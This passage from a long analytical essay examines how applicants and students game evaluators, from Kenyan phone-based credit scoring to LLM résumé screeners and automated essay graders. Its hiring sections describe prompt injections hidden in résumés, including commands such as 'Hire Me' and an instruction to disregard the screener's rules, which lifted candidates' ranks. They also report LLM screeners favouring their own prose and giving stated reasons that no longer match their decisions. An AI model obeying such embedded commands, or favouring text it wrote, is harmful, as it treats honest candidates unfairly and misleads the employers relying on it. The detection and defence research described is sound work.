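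Participants made larger errors with four unequal parts. They spent 4.11 hours too few on the interview, the most important part. Eighteen of the 24 put time into the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these people either overestimated the profile's weight or disliked leaving any part untouched. When two parts had similar weights, some people put too much time into the one with the lower starting mark, which misjudged weights alone don't explain.

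The groups were small, and the participants had little at stake. They earned $16 an hour for a task that took about five and a half minutes, and someone preparing a real application might think harder. But they also had a complete and truthful explanation of the rule, which real applicants rarely get.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that applicants who misjudge a scoring rule can harm a firm more than perfectly rational ones, so rational agents are not always the hardest test for an evaluator. A rational applicant who is qualified but starts just below the threshold makes the small change needed to get in, while one who misreads the weights spends effort on the wrong feature and falls short. If more qualified than unqualified people fail in this way, the firm loses more good applicants than bad ones, and would have been better off with skilled gamers. In some cases the firm does worse even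 if it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule.

### Paying phone users to fool an app

In Kenya, lenders use smartphone apps to score borrowers by how they use their phones, and about 27% of adults had a digital loan outstanding in 2018. One fraudster spent several months testing a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a field experiment with 1,557 people in Nairobi that imitated such an app. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what it predicted about them, for example that they had a high income. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) gives revised estimates.

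#### Measuring the cost of manipulation

The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behaviour, which gave the researchers a baseline. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few participants instead lost money for each action.

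The researchers could infer the cost of manipulation from how far each payment moved behaviour. They too assumed a quadratic cost, ½cΔ² for changing a behaviour by Δ, so someone who earns β per action stops when cΔ = β. The cost parameter is therefore

c = β / Δ

For outgoing texts, c was about 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text would lead to about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was 0.48, so the same payment per call would lead to about two more calls a week. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate because they depend on someone else. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

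According to the 2020 version, the researchers held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each behaviour, and introduced every participant to a discussion of how to do it. They compare this to hiring friendly hackers to find security holes. The measured costs may therefore be closer to those of people who have had time to learn the tricks than to those of newcomers.

#### A rule that expects gaming

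An ordinary rule chooses its weights to predict well from people's natural behaviour. The ordinary rules in the experiment used LASSO, a standard method that also keeps the number of features small. The strategy-robust rule instead predicts from what people will do once the rule is in force. With natural behaviour x, weights β, a constant α and the true value y, it minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

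where β/c is the manipulation that the rule itself will cause. An ordinary rule leaves out that term. Both kinds of rule in the experiment used at most three features, so that people could understand them on a small screen.

For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate, and the reward for calls to 0.542 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

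If all applicants raise their scores by the same amount, their order stays the same and the evaluator can subtract the difference, so a feature doesn't need to be penalised merely because everyone manipulates it. Manipulation makes predictions less accurate when some applicants do much more of it than others, because a high score may then reflect either the quality being measured or skill at gaming. Xie and colleagues' theoretical applicants all make the same change, so this problem can't arise among them. A useful simulated population needs members who differ in how easily they can game the rule.

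#### What happened when people knew the rule

In the last phase, Björkegren and colleagues offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule also got a calculator with sliders that showed how their behaviour would affect their pay. The researchers measured each rule's error in dollars, as the typical gap between what it paid a person and what it should have paid given that person's true characteristics.

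| Typical error, all outcomes together | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction with the rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured with the rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Measured with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Once people knew the rules, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the gap was 5% and could easily have been due to chance. Disclosure increased the ordinary rule's error by 23%. If a lender had switched to the robust rule when it disclosed its rule, error would have increased by only 9.3%. The 2020 version put that increase at about 8%.

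The model was much less accurate in predicting how much manipulation would increase the ordinary rule's error. It predicted an error of $7.78, more than twice the error without manipulation, but the measured error was $4.64. The model was this far off even though it used costs measured in the same experiment, partly on the same people. One possible reason is that people find it harder to act on three simultaneous incentives than on a single payment per text, just as Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants struggled when the weights differed. The theory ranked the two rules correctly, but a lender that used it to forecast losses would have greatly overestimated them.

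People who didn't know the rule were poor at guessing it. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that reduced their pay. Among people who saw the rule, 75% were in the direction that increased their pay, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Xie and colleagues' language models also worked without seeing the rule, but did well in most settings. Their task was easier, because guessing that an employer wants computer skills takes no inside knowledge, while few people would know whether high earners send more texts or fewer.

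The experiment has limits as evidence about lending. The phone features explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured outcomes for which the two rules differed enough to compare. These outcomes tend to be sensitive to manipulation, so the robust rule's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. They also lost a week of data to technical problems.

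#### Could someone have guessed the costs?

Running a field experiment before every deployment would be expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much a typical Kenyan phone user would change each behaviour for a given payment. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

Even these rough guesses had some value. The researchers built robust rules from the guessed costs and used their model of behaviour to predict how the rules would perform. For income, the predicted error was $3.88 for the ordinary rule once disclosed, $3.64 for the rule built from guessed costs and $3.59 for the rule built from measured costs, so the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. For intelligence they achieved none. The four-fifths is only a rough indication, because it comes from a model that had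 already overestimated the damage to ordinary rules.

Researchers could give LLM agents the same survey, asking how many extra texts a person would send for two cents each, and compare the answers with what Kenyans did. This would test the models against human behaviour instead of a formula.

### When the adviser is part of the population

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model is a reasonable proxy for people who follow LLM advice, though the loan results are a large exception. The conclusion does not extend to people who decide for themselves. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' study, 6 of the 48 participants found the best answer when the weights were unequal. In Kenya, people damaged the ordinary rule far less than the theory predicted. An LLM agent that matched the theory perfectly would have mispredicted people's behavior in both studies, so agreement between LLMs and theory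 is weak evidence about people.

Like people, the models spread their effort more evenly than the theory recommends. But the models weren't given the rule, and it makes sense to spread effort when you don't know what counts. Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants could see the weights in a bar chart and spread their effort anyway. If the models had the same chart, they might well work out the right answer and stop resembling people. GPT-5 was already closer to the theory than the two older models in three of the five settings.

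Xie and colleagues reasonably reply that their simulation doesn't need LLMs to imitate people. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial language models, and they increasingly ask them how to get a job, a loan or a university place. If applicants follow this advice, it will affect the applications the evaluator receives. A simulation that collects the advice therefore directly observes one real cause of applicants' behaviour, even if the model is bad at predicting what the same people would do on their own.

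The strength of this reply depends on how many applicants ask for advice and how closely they follow it. In the simulated hiring setting, following GPT-5's advice exactly raises an applicant's score by 0.312 on average. If 10% of applicants do this and the rest change nothing, the average score across all applicants rises by about 0.03, and if 60% do, it rises by about 0.19. The employer has to find out the actual share some other way, perhaps by surveying applicants. The model also matters, since GPT-4.1's advice raised scores only about half as much as GPT-5's.

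What applicants ask also matters. Xie and colleagues asked the model for a worthwhile way to spend effort and told it nothing about how the employer decides. A real applicant might paste in the job advertisement, describe what happened to a friend who applied, or ask outright how to beat the screening software. The same model could give each applicant different advice, and an employer that simulated only requests like Xie and colleagues' would miss those differences.

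## Job seekers and AI résumé screening

A real job seeker can put any words in an application, unlike the simulated applicants of Xie and colleagues. Hiring is one of the few fields where researchers have both tested a trick under controlled conditions and counted how many people use it.

### One sentence of self-praise

Baxi and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, to rank ten synthetic résumés for a real IT support specialist advertisement. They then added one sentence, which contained no new qualifications, to a single résumé and compared that résumé's rank before and after. The milder version was "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate." The stronger version was a command to classify the candidate as fully qualified and superior to everyone else, whatever the résumé contained. The researchers ran each test 100 times, shuffling the résumés.

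In the first pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job.

| One résumé altered among ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise: average places gained | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Praise: share of rounds with a gain | 86% | 7% |
| Command: average places gained | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Command: share of rounds with a gain | 85% | 60% |

With ten equal candidates, the average rank is 5.5, so an altered résumé can rise by at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek therefore came close to putting the altered résumé first every time. The praise barely changed GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the model often followed the command, so an employer who tested it with praise alone would have thought it safe.

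The second pool had five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years. With the command, DeepSeek moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average. These candidates would normally rank sixth to tenth, or eighth on average, so the command took them to first or second. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. That fairly describes the praise, which lifted DeepSeek's weaker candidates in 41% of rounds, but it understates the command's effect. On GPT-4o-mini, the command lifted weaker candidates by 2.6 places and the praise did not lift them.

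The researchers also altered several résumés at once. With DeepSeek and ten equal candidates, the average gain fell steadily as more résumés carried the sentence, and approached zero once about eight of the ten did. Much of this is arithmetic, because ten candidates can't all move up. If k of them carry the sentence and take the top k places, their average gain is

(10 − k) / 2

which is 4.5 places for one user, 1 place for eight and none for ten. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the model had stopped responding to the sentence.

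Baxi and colleagues decided which résumés to alter, so no candidate in the experiment chose whether to cheat. They also used one job, one résumé template and one measure of quality, years of experience, so the gains may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's candidate-matching product and 113,405 from employers' applicant tracking systems. In their main detector, a program first picks out text that a reader could hardly see, for instance because the font is smaller than 4 points or the colour nearly matches the page. A language model then judges whether that text looks like an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total.

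The hidden content was most often skills, but it also included work experience, credentials and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Commands made up 9.5% of cases in the candidate-matching data and 4.3% in the other dataset. These shares imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained commands. Some commands were as blunt as "Hire Me", while about 60% combined several techniques. One told the model to disregard its instructions and then added praise almost identical to Baxi and colleagues' milder sentence. None contained text that a program had optimised against a particular model, as a worst-case search does.

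Most applicants who hide text in their résumés hide keywords, which Baxi and colleagues did not test. Some were already doing so in 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, presumably to get past keyword-matching software. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that keywords may still be the better choice. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. A hidden "10 years Python experience" fits one of those fields, but a hidden command may be discarded because it has no matching field.

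The 1% figure is less certain than the sample size suggests. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound because their detector must miss some cases, but their manual checks imply that about 14% of the résumés it flagged were innocent, which inflates the figure. They also read 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found no hidden text. That result is still compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among such résumés, so the overall share could be several times higher than 1%. All the résumés came through one company, and the figure excludes visible lies and text polished by a language model.

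No type of applicant stands out. In the candidate-matching data, the trick appeared at a rate of 0.56% among people with doctorates (only seven cases) and 1.4% among people with 15 to 20 years of experience. A modeller could not reproduce these data by giving the trick to only one kind of applicant.

### Catching keywords and resisting commands

Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose prompt injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptGuard caught 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor caught 7. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged roughly 9,700 résumés in total, so only 0.9% of its flags were correct, compared with the 1% expected from picking résumés at random.

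These detectors read the extracted text, in which a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one. Comparing what a person can see with what the software extracts works much better, and Zhang and colleagues' main detector does this for about a hundredth of a US cent per résumé. HireEZ now uses both of their detectors. An applicant could respond by making the same keywords visible, and a check for hidden text wouldn't find them. The employer would then at least read the same résumé as the software, and could ask about the claims at an interview.

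Commands embedded in résumés need a different remedy. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models as screeners, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Its safeguards mark which text came from the candidate and state who may change the screening rules. They reduced compliance with embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%, though the benefit varied between models. Roy and colleagues also found that an embedded request could make a model's stated reasons inconsistent with its decision, even when the decision didn't change, which could mislead a recruiter who relied on those reasons. The safeguards don't address false keywords, because a list of skills contains no command.

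### Why one applicant in a hundred?

Few people try the trick, even though a single sentence can lift a candidate by four places. An invented example shows how far it would spread if applicants copied whatever works. Suppose ten equally good candidates compete for three interviews, and a hidden sentence always puts its users above everyone else, as it nearly did with DeepSeek.

| Rivals already using the sentence | Chance of an interview with it | Chance without it |
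|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | 30% | 0% |

Applicants do better with the sentence in every row, so if they copied whoever succeeded, they would all end up using it. Each would then have a 30% chance, the same as if nobody had cheated, but anyone who stopped using it would have no chance. The shrinking benefit that Baxi and colleagues measured would not stop the spread, because they compared each rank with a pool in which nobody cheats. An applicant deciding whether to cheat has to compare it with the result of being the only honest one.

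Crowding also can't explain why so few real résumés contain hidden text. If 1% of applicants hide text, an applicant who does so in a pool of ten will be the only one about 91% of the time (0.99 to the ninth power). In the experiment, the gains were largest when only one applicant hid text.

Doubt and fear might explain it better. Let w be the chance that the employer's screener responds to the sentence, and d the chance that the employer notices it and rejects the applicant. If no rival uses it, the applicant's chance of an interview is

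(1 − d) × (0.3 + 0.7w)

compared with 0.3 for staying honest. If w is 50%, the trick pays as long as d is below about 54%. If w is only 10%, it pays only when d is below about 19%. A modest risk of detection is therefore enough to deter someone who thinks the trick seldom works.

But if all applicants held the same beliefs, the trick would be worth trying for all of them or for none. A rate that stays near 1% suggests that applicants differ. Perhaps 20% have heard of the trick, a quarter of those expect it to work, and a fifth of those are willing to use it, which gives 1%. Or perhaps 5% have heard of it, half of those expect it to work, and 40% of those are willing to use it, which also gives 1%. If a popular video then raised awareness to 50%, use would rise to 2.5% in the first case and 10% in the second. A survey of applicants could help distinguish between these cases, since the 1% rate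 of hidden text fits both.

Job seekers may also copy tricks more slowly than agents do in models such as Couto and colleagues', where successful strategies spread through the population. Job seekers can't see the hidden text in a rival's résumé, and they seldom learn why an employer turned them down. Someone who adds hidden text and gets an interview can't tell whether the text was the reason.

### Letting a language model write the application

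Far more people use a language model to write part of their application, which carries little risk. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, studied 697 applications to a Ghanaian non-profit that places graduates as teachers in rural schools. Applicants had to write six short essays in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. A detection program classified 45% of the essays as the work of a language model, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. The same program classified none of the previous year's essays that way.

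The applicants and jobs differ from hireEZ's, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 60% versus 1%. A more likely explanation is that hiding text takes extra work and may lead to rejection, while having ChatGPT draft six essays saves hours. In the best-response formula, using ChatGPT is a net saving, so it can be worth doing even if it adds nothing to the score.

An applicant who uses a language model to explain a real teaching philosophy isn't gaming the screening, but a model can also supply a philosophy to an applicant who has none. The LLM-written essays were about 11% longer than the others and 55% less likely to include specific information, such as the applicant's university.

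The Ghanaian graders adapted as well. They initially gave LLM-written essays higher marks, but they became more sceptical as they read more applications, and the gap halved. GPT-4 also graded every essay but did not discount LLM-written text in this way. Yet when Awuah and colleagues let its grades alone decide who went on to an interview, the share of applicants eventually hired rose by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. Part of the increase may come from inviting more people, since GPT-4 graded more generously than the human graders and the pass mark was fixed. Even so, applicants' heavy use of language models had not made the AI screener useless.

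#### Screeners that prefer their own prose

An AI screener may also favour text that resembles its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the probability of choosing their own summary minus the probability of choosing the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own 91% of the time. The researchers also compared three of the models with human judges, and all three preferred their own summaries even where the judges thought the human one was better.

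Preferences between models were weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Part of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for the style that language models share.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screener. The screener selected four of the ten résumés for interviews. Résumés with the screener's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real pools don't contain every candidate twice, so these percentages are a poor forecast of how much an applicant would gain by using the screener's summary.

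A larger and more recent test found much smaller effects. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for ten jobs, with 50 candidates per job. Nine of those models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured model, scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, the least favoured, scored 0.53 below. When the screeners also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. By comparison, strong candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderate ones on the CV alone.

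The choice of writing model could still matter near the cut-off. In the worst pairing that Pagan and colleagues found, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote the letters. An applicant would have trouble exploiting this, because the best model depends on how the employer screens. GPT-4o-mini's letters scored 0.44 points above average when screeners saw only the letter, but 0.05 below when they also saw the CV. Self-preference also varied between models. When screeners saw the CV, it was 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

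The two studies differ in ways that probably explain much of the contrast. Xu and colleagues' models saw only two summaries and had to pick one, so a slight preference could settle every comparison. Pagan and colleagues' models gave scores and, in the more realistic condition, also saw a full CV. Their study includes no human-written letters, so it can't show how much an applicant loses by writing without a language model. An employer who tests a screener on one isolated part of an application may find a real weakness and still greatly overestimate its effect on who gets hired.

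Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce AI screeners' preference for their own writing over human writing. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61% and LLaMA-3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Letting two much smaller models outvote the screener reduced self-preference to 30% and 23%, respectively. The small models have little self-preference, but they may also be worse at judging résumés, which a measure of bias alone would not show.

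### What applicants think a machine wants

People may also change how they describe themselves simply because they have heard that an AI will assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human assessor. One study asked people to rate how analytically they approach tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a person was and 5.85 when an AI was. People adjusted their answers for a human assessor too, but by less than half as much.

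The effect also appeared when something was at stake. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event planner jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human. The 278 applicants' self-ratings averaged 4.41 out of 7 for the AI and 4.02 for the human, though the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In a randomised study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes to qualify for a research pool, and those facing an algorithm ranked the analytical ones somewhat higher.

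Participants' beliefs about what AI is good at seem to drive the change. When the researchers asked them to write about why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. The effect shrank but remained when participants were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a person would make the final decision.

Small shifts in the average score can change who is selected. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people scoring above 6 on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of these people would have passed the cutoff by chance, since few people answer the same questions identically twice, so the effect of the assessor itself is probably smaller.

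Applicants can adapt their behaviour to an AI evaluator even when there isn't one. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had just taken a company's game-based hiring assessment. Applicants who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was judging them reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12). According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the company's software doesn't use AI.

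This is a problem for simulations built on best responses, because their formula starts from the evaluator's actual rule. Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants at least had a chart of the weights, even if they misread it, but Goergen and colleagues' participants had only a general idea of what machines score highly. To reproduce the second group's behaviour, a modeller would have to give the agents that idea instead of the rule. The employer could change what applicants do just by telling them what the system rewards.

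#### Longer captions and more pasting

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, measured what people produce for an AI assessor instead of how they describe themselves. They paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs. Half expected ChatGPT to grade the captions and half expected a graduate student. Both groups saw the same criteria: interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

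People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than the other group, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on each, 85 seconds against 94. They pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as from a language model.

Whether the captions written for ChatGPT were worse depends on whether the grades are adjusted for length. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions out of 9. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower marks than the others, 6.05 against 6.32, while the students gave them slightly higher marks, 5.07 against 4.97. But the students also rewarded length, by about 1 point per 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in the captions written for ChatGPT account for about 0.22 points. After adjusting for length, the students' marks for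 these captions would have been about 0.12 lower than for the others. Almog and colleagues conclude that both kinds of grader found lower quality for a given length. An employer who values detail might still prefer the longer captions.

The participants seem to have misjudged their graders. Greater length raised the marks students gave about twice as much as it raised the marks ChatGPT gave. But the researchers suspect that participants writing for a person kept their captions short because they expected a person to like concise writing.

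Twenty-six of the 208 participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and produced roughly three-quarters of all the pasted captions. A simulation in which every agent pasted 15% of the time would match the overall average but misrepresent nearly every participant's behavior.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with LLM agents, although both would suit the purpose. A researcher could give an agent the same application twice, once with an AI named as the assessor and once with a person, and compare the shift with the quarter of a point that Goergen and colleagues measured. Both papers are public, so a model may reproduce the result because it learned it in training. A trait or task that neither paper covers would make a fairer test, but someone would have to run the experiment on people first.

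## Students and automated graders

Gaming is easier to measure in an exam than in hiring, because the examiner knows the right answer. If a program writes a worthless response and the automated grader accepts it, the grader has made a mistake. In hiring, a résumé with hidden text may still belong to the best candidate, so accepting it is not necessarily a mistake.

### Medical students who don't know the answer

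In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tested a grader called ACTA on a medical exam. Each exam item describes a patient and asks a question, such as what the most likely diagnosis is. In one, a 26-year-old man has tingling fingers and toes and weakening legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome. ACTA finds the most similar answer that people have already marked and, if it is similar enough, gives the new answer the same mark. On 36,735 real answers to 71 questions, it performed nearly as well as human markers.

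The researchers then simulated three things a student might do when stuck. A program picked words from the case description at random, in sequence or from a list of medical terms. ChatGPT wrote summaries of the case to serve as answers. Other responses mixed the right answer with plausible wrong ones, and the exam's guidelines count such responses as incorrect. These methods produced too many responses to use, so the researchers kept a random 5%.

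| | Words from the case | Summary of the case | Right and wrong answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated responses | 14,657 | 573 | 584 |
| Accepted by ACTA at first | 6.1% | 18.9% | 43.5% |
| Accepted after retraining on all three kinds | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Accepted after retraining on the other two kinds only | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Accepted by GPT-4 (100 of each) | 11% | 3% | 1% |

The strategies came from an earlier study by Peter Baldwin and colleagues. According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, five ways of reusing the case description fooled a similar grader 6% to 16% of the time in that study, and listing several answers, one of them correct, fooled it 57% of the time.

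These rates don't show which students would gain from listing several answers, because every simulated list included the right one. Suppose a student has narrowed the diagnosis to two equally likely diseases. Choosing one earns the mark half the time, but listing both earns it only 43.5% of the time. With three equally likely diseases, choosing one works 33% of the time, so listing all three is better if ACTA accepts longer lists just as often. A student with no idea may leave the right answer off the list. Listing several answers is therefore most useful to students with partial knowledge, and predicting how often it would be used requires knowing how many such students there are. The study has no data on what real examinees try, and its authors acknowledge that their simulated responses may not reflect the variety of real behaviour.

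### Retraining on simulated answers

Retraining ACTA on real responses and 70% of the simulated ones reduced its acceptance rate for the remaining simulated responses to below 5% for every strategy. This was a fairly easy test, since the same programs had written both the training and the test responses.

The researchers also trained the grader on two of the three strategies and tested it on the third. This gave some protection against the unseen strategy, but not reliably. Acceptance of mixed answers fell from 43.5% to 6.7%, and acceptance of summaries fell from 18.9% to 4.0%, but acceptance of words picked from the case rose slightly, from 6.1% to 6.7%. Combining ACTA with several medical language models lowered this last figure to 4.0%.

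It is hard to tell how much this protection harmed honest students. The researchers measured accuracy on real answers with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader accepts. The score was 0.9845 before retraining and 0.98 in the test with unfamiliar tricks. If the second figure were really 0.975, which also rounds to 0.98, the grader would be making about 60% more mistakes than before. The F1 score also doesn't show how many of the mistakes are right answers marked wrong, which is the error an honest student would care about.

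Wrong labels could cause that error. The researchers labelled all 15,814 simulated responses as incorrect, but three exactly matched real answers that human markers had accepted. The researchers considered this tolerable, but a search for exact matches would miss a simulated response that gave the right answer in new words. Training on such a response would teach the grader to reject a correct answer. Anyone who repeats this exercise should have an expert read at least the simulated responses that the original grader accepted, since some may deserve the mark.

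GPT-4 marked 93% of a sample of real answers correctly, but it had almost the opposite weaknesses to ACTA. It rejected 99 of 100 mixed answers but accepted 11 of 100 sets of words picked from the case. The researchers read its explanations and found that it sometimes worked out the diagnosis from the question and then gave the student credit for it. An exam board that replaced one grader with the other would therefore need to repeat the simulation. Graders built on language models are also open to more technical attacks. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding adversarial text can change the marks they give.

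### Repetition, nonsense and keywords

In 2001, Donald Powers and colleagues challenged 27 writers to trick e-rater, an automated essay scorer developed by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants. ETS's *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014) summarises the results. The writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists, and all were given a description of how e-rater worked. They wrote 30 essays that they expected to score higher than they deserved. E-rater scored 26 of these above the human readers' average, 20 of them by at least one point on a six-point scale. The writers were less successful at getting scores that were too low, succeeding with 10 of 24 essays.

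Repeating paragraphs several times was among the most effective tricks. A simple program could have found it by duplicating the paragraphs of ordinary essays and comparing the scores before and after. ETS later described this kind of test in a patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*. Some writers instead rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Programming a computer to write such essays would have been harder in 2001, but a language model can now write them.

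*Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of e-rater send repetitive essays to human raters. FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* describes a Virginia pupil who received the top mark from another ETS system for an essay that began by repeating the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked."

#### A nonsense generator

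In 2014, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three undergraduates took four weekly meetings to build BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. Sixteen received the top score, and all but two of those were between 950 and 999 words long.

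BABEL was a simple simulation, and it quickly exposed a weakness in e-rater because its makers had read ETS's published description of the grader. But students could not use BABEL in an exam room. Perelman expected them to memorise long words and pad their essays instead, and he criticised ETS for developing a detector for BABEL essays that would almost certainly miss essays written that way. Retraining a grader on simulated answers carries the same risk, because the grader may learn to recognise the program that wrote the answers rather than the trick they use.

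There is some indirect evidence that students memorise text. E-rater scored mainland Chinese test takers more than half a point higher than human raters did on one type of GRE essay. ETS's researchers suggested that coaching schools, which teach students to reproduce large chunks of text in the exam, might be part of the reason.

#### Full marks for a list of words

Pupils needed no special knowledge to fool Edgenuity, an online learning platform that American schools used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* describes a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who, in 2020, got 50% on his first history assignment less than a second after submitting it. His mother inferred from the speed that a program had marked it, and he was soon getting 100% by using the right keywords.

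According to the company's website, which The Independent quoted, an answer to an activity scored automatically by keywords received 0% if it contained none of them and 100% if it contained at least one. Teachers could review the marks, though students complained that teachers didn't seem to. Some pupils pasted the question into the answer box. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reports that one former user submitted batches of related words "only when I was completely clueless", and told a reporter that this worked more often than not.

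These pupils were doing almost exactly what the medical study's word-picking program does. Either running that program on Edgenuity or reading the website would have exposed the problem within minutes. One pupil's trick earned full marks "pretty much every time", but the same trick worked on ACTA only 6.1% of the time, so testers can't tell much about how well a trick works just from knowing it exists. More than 20,000 American schools were using Edgenuity, but Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* notes that short answers were only a small part of the work. The news reports don't show how many pupils used keywords.

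### Templates that change with the detector

The clearest record of gaming over time comes from the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect access to jobs, university places and residency. Some test takers memorise templates, ready-made essays with gaps for words about the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares essays with known templates. On 106 test essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the other 51.

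After Pearson began using the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Recent essays and social media posts showed that test takers had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them. Online advisers were telling them that the "algorithm had changed". Each later release of the detector produced a jump in detections, followed by another decline. Pearson withheld the dates and percentages, so the published graph doesn't show how long each release remained effective.

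A program could have filled in templates from the internet and shown that the essay scorer rewarded them. It could also have invented new templates for Pearson to block in advance. But the templates that matter are the ones that influencers and coaching companies promote, and a program that only fills in gaps can't predict which ones those will be.

The detector seemed to improve how people prepared. Samant and colleagues found that online videos increasingly told test takers to address the question, write more than single words in the gaps and correct their grammar. Test takers who follow this advice will put some of their effort into genuine improvement.

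### Simulated pupils who know too much

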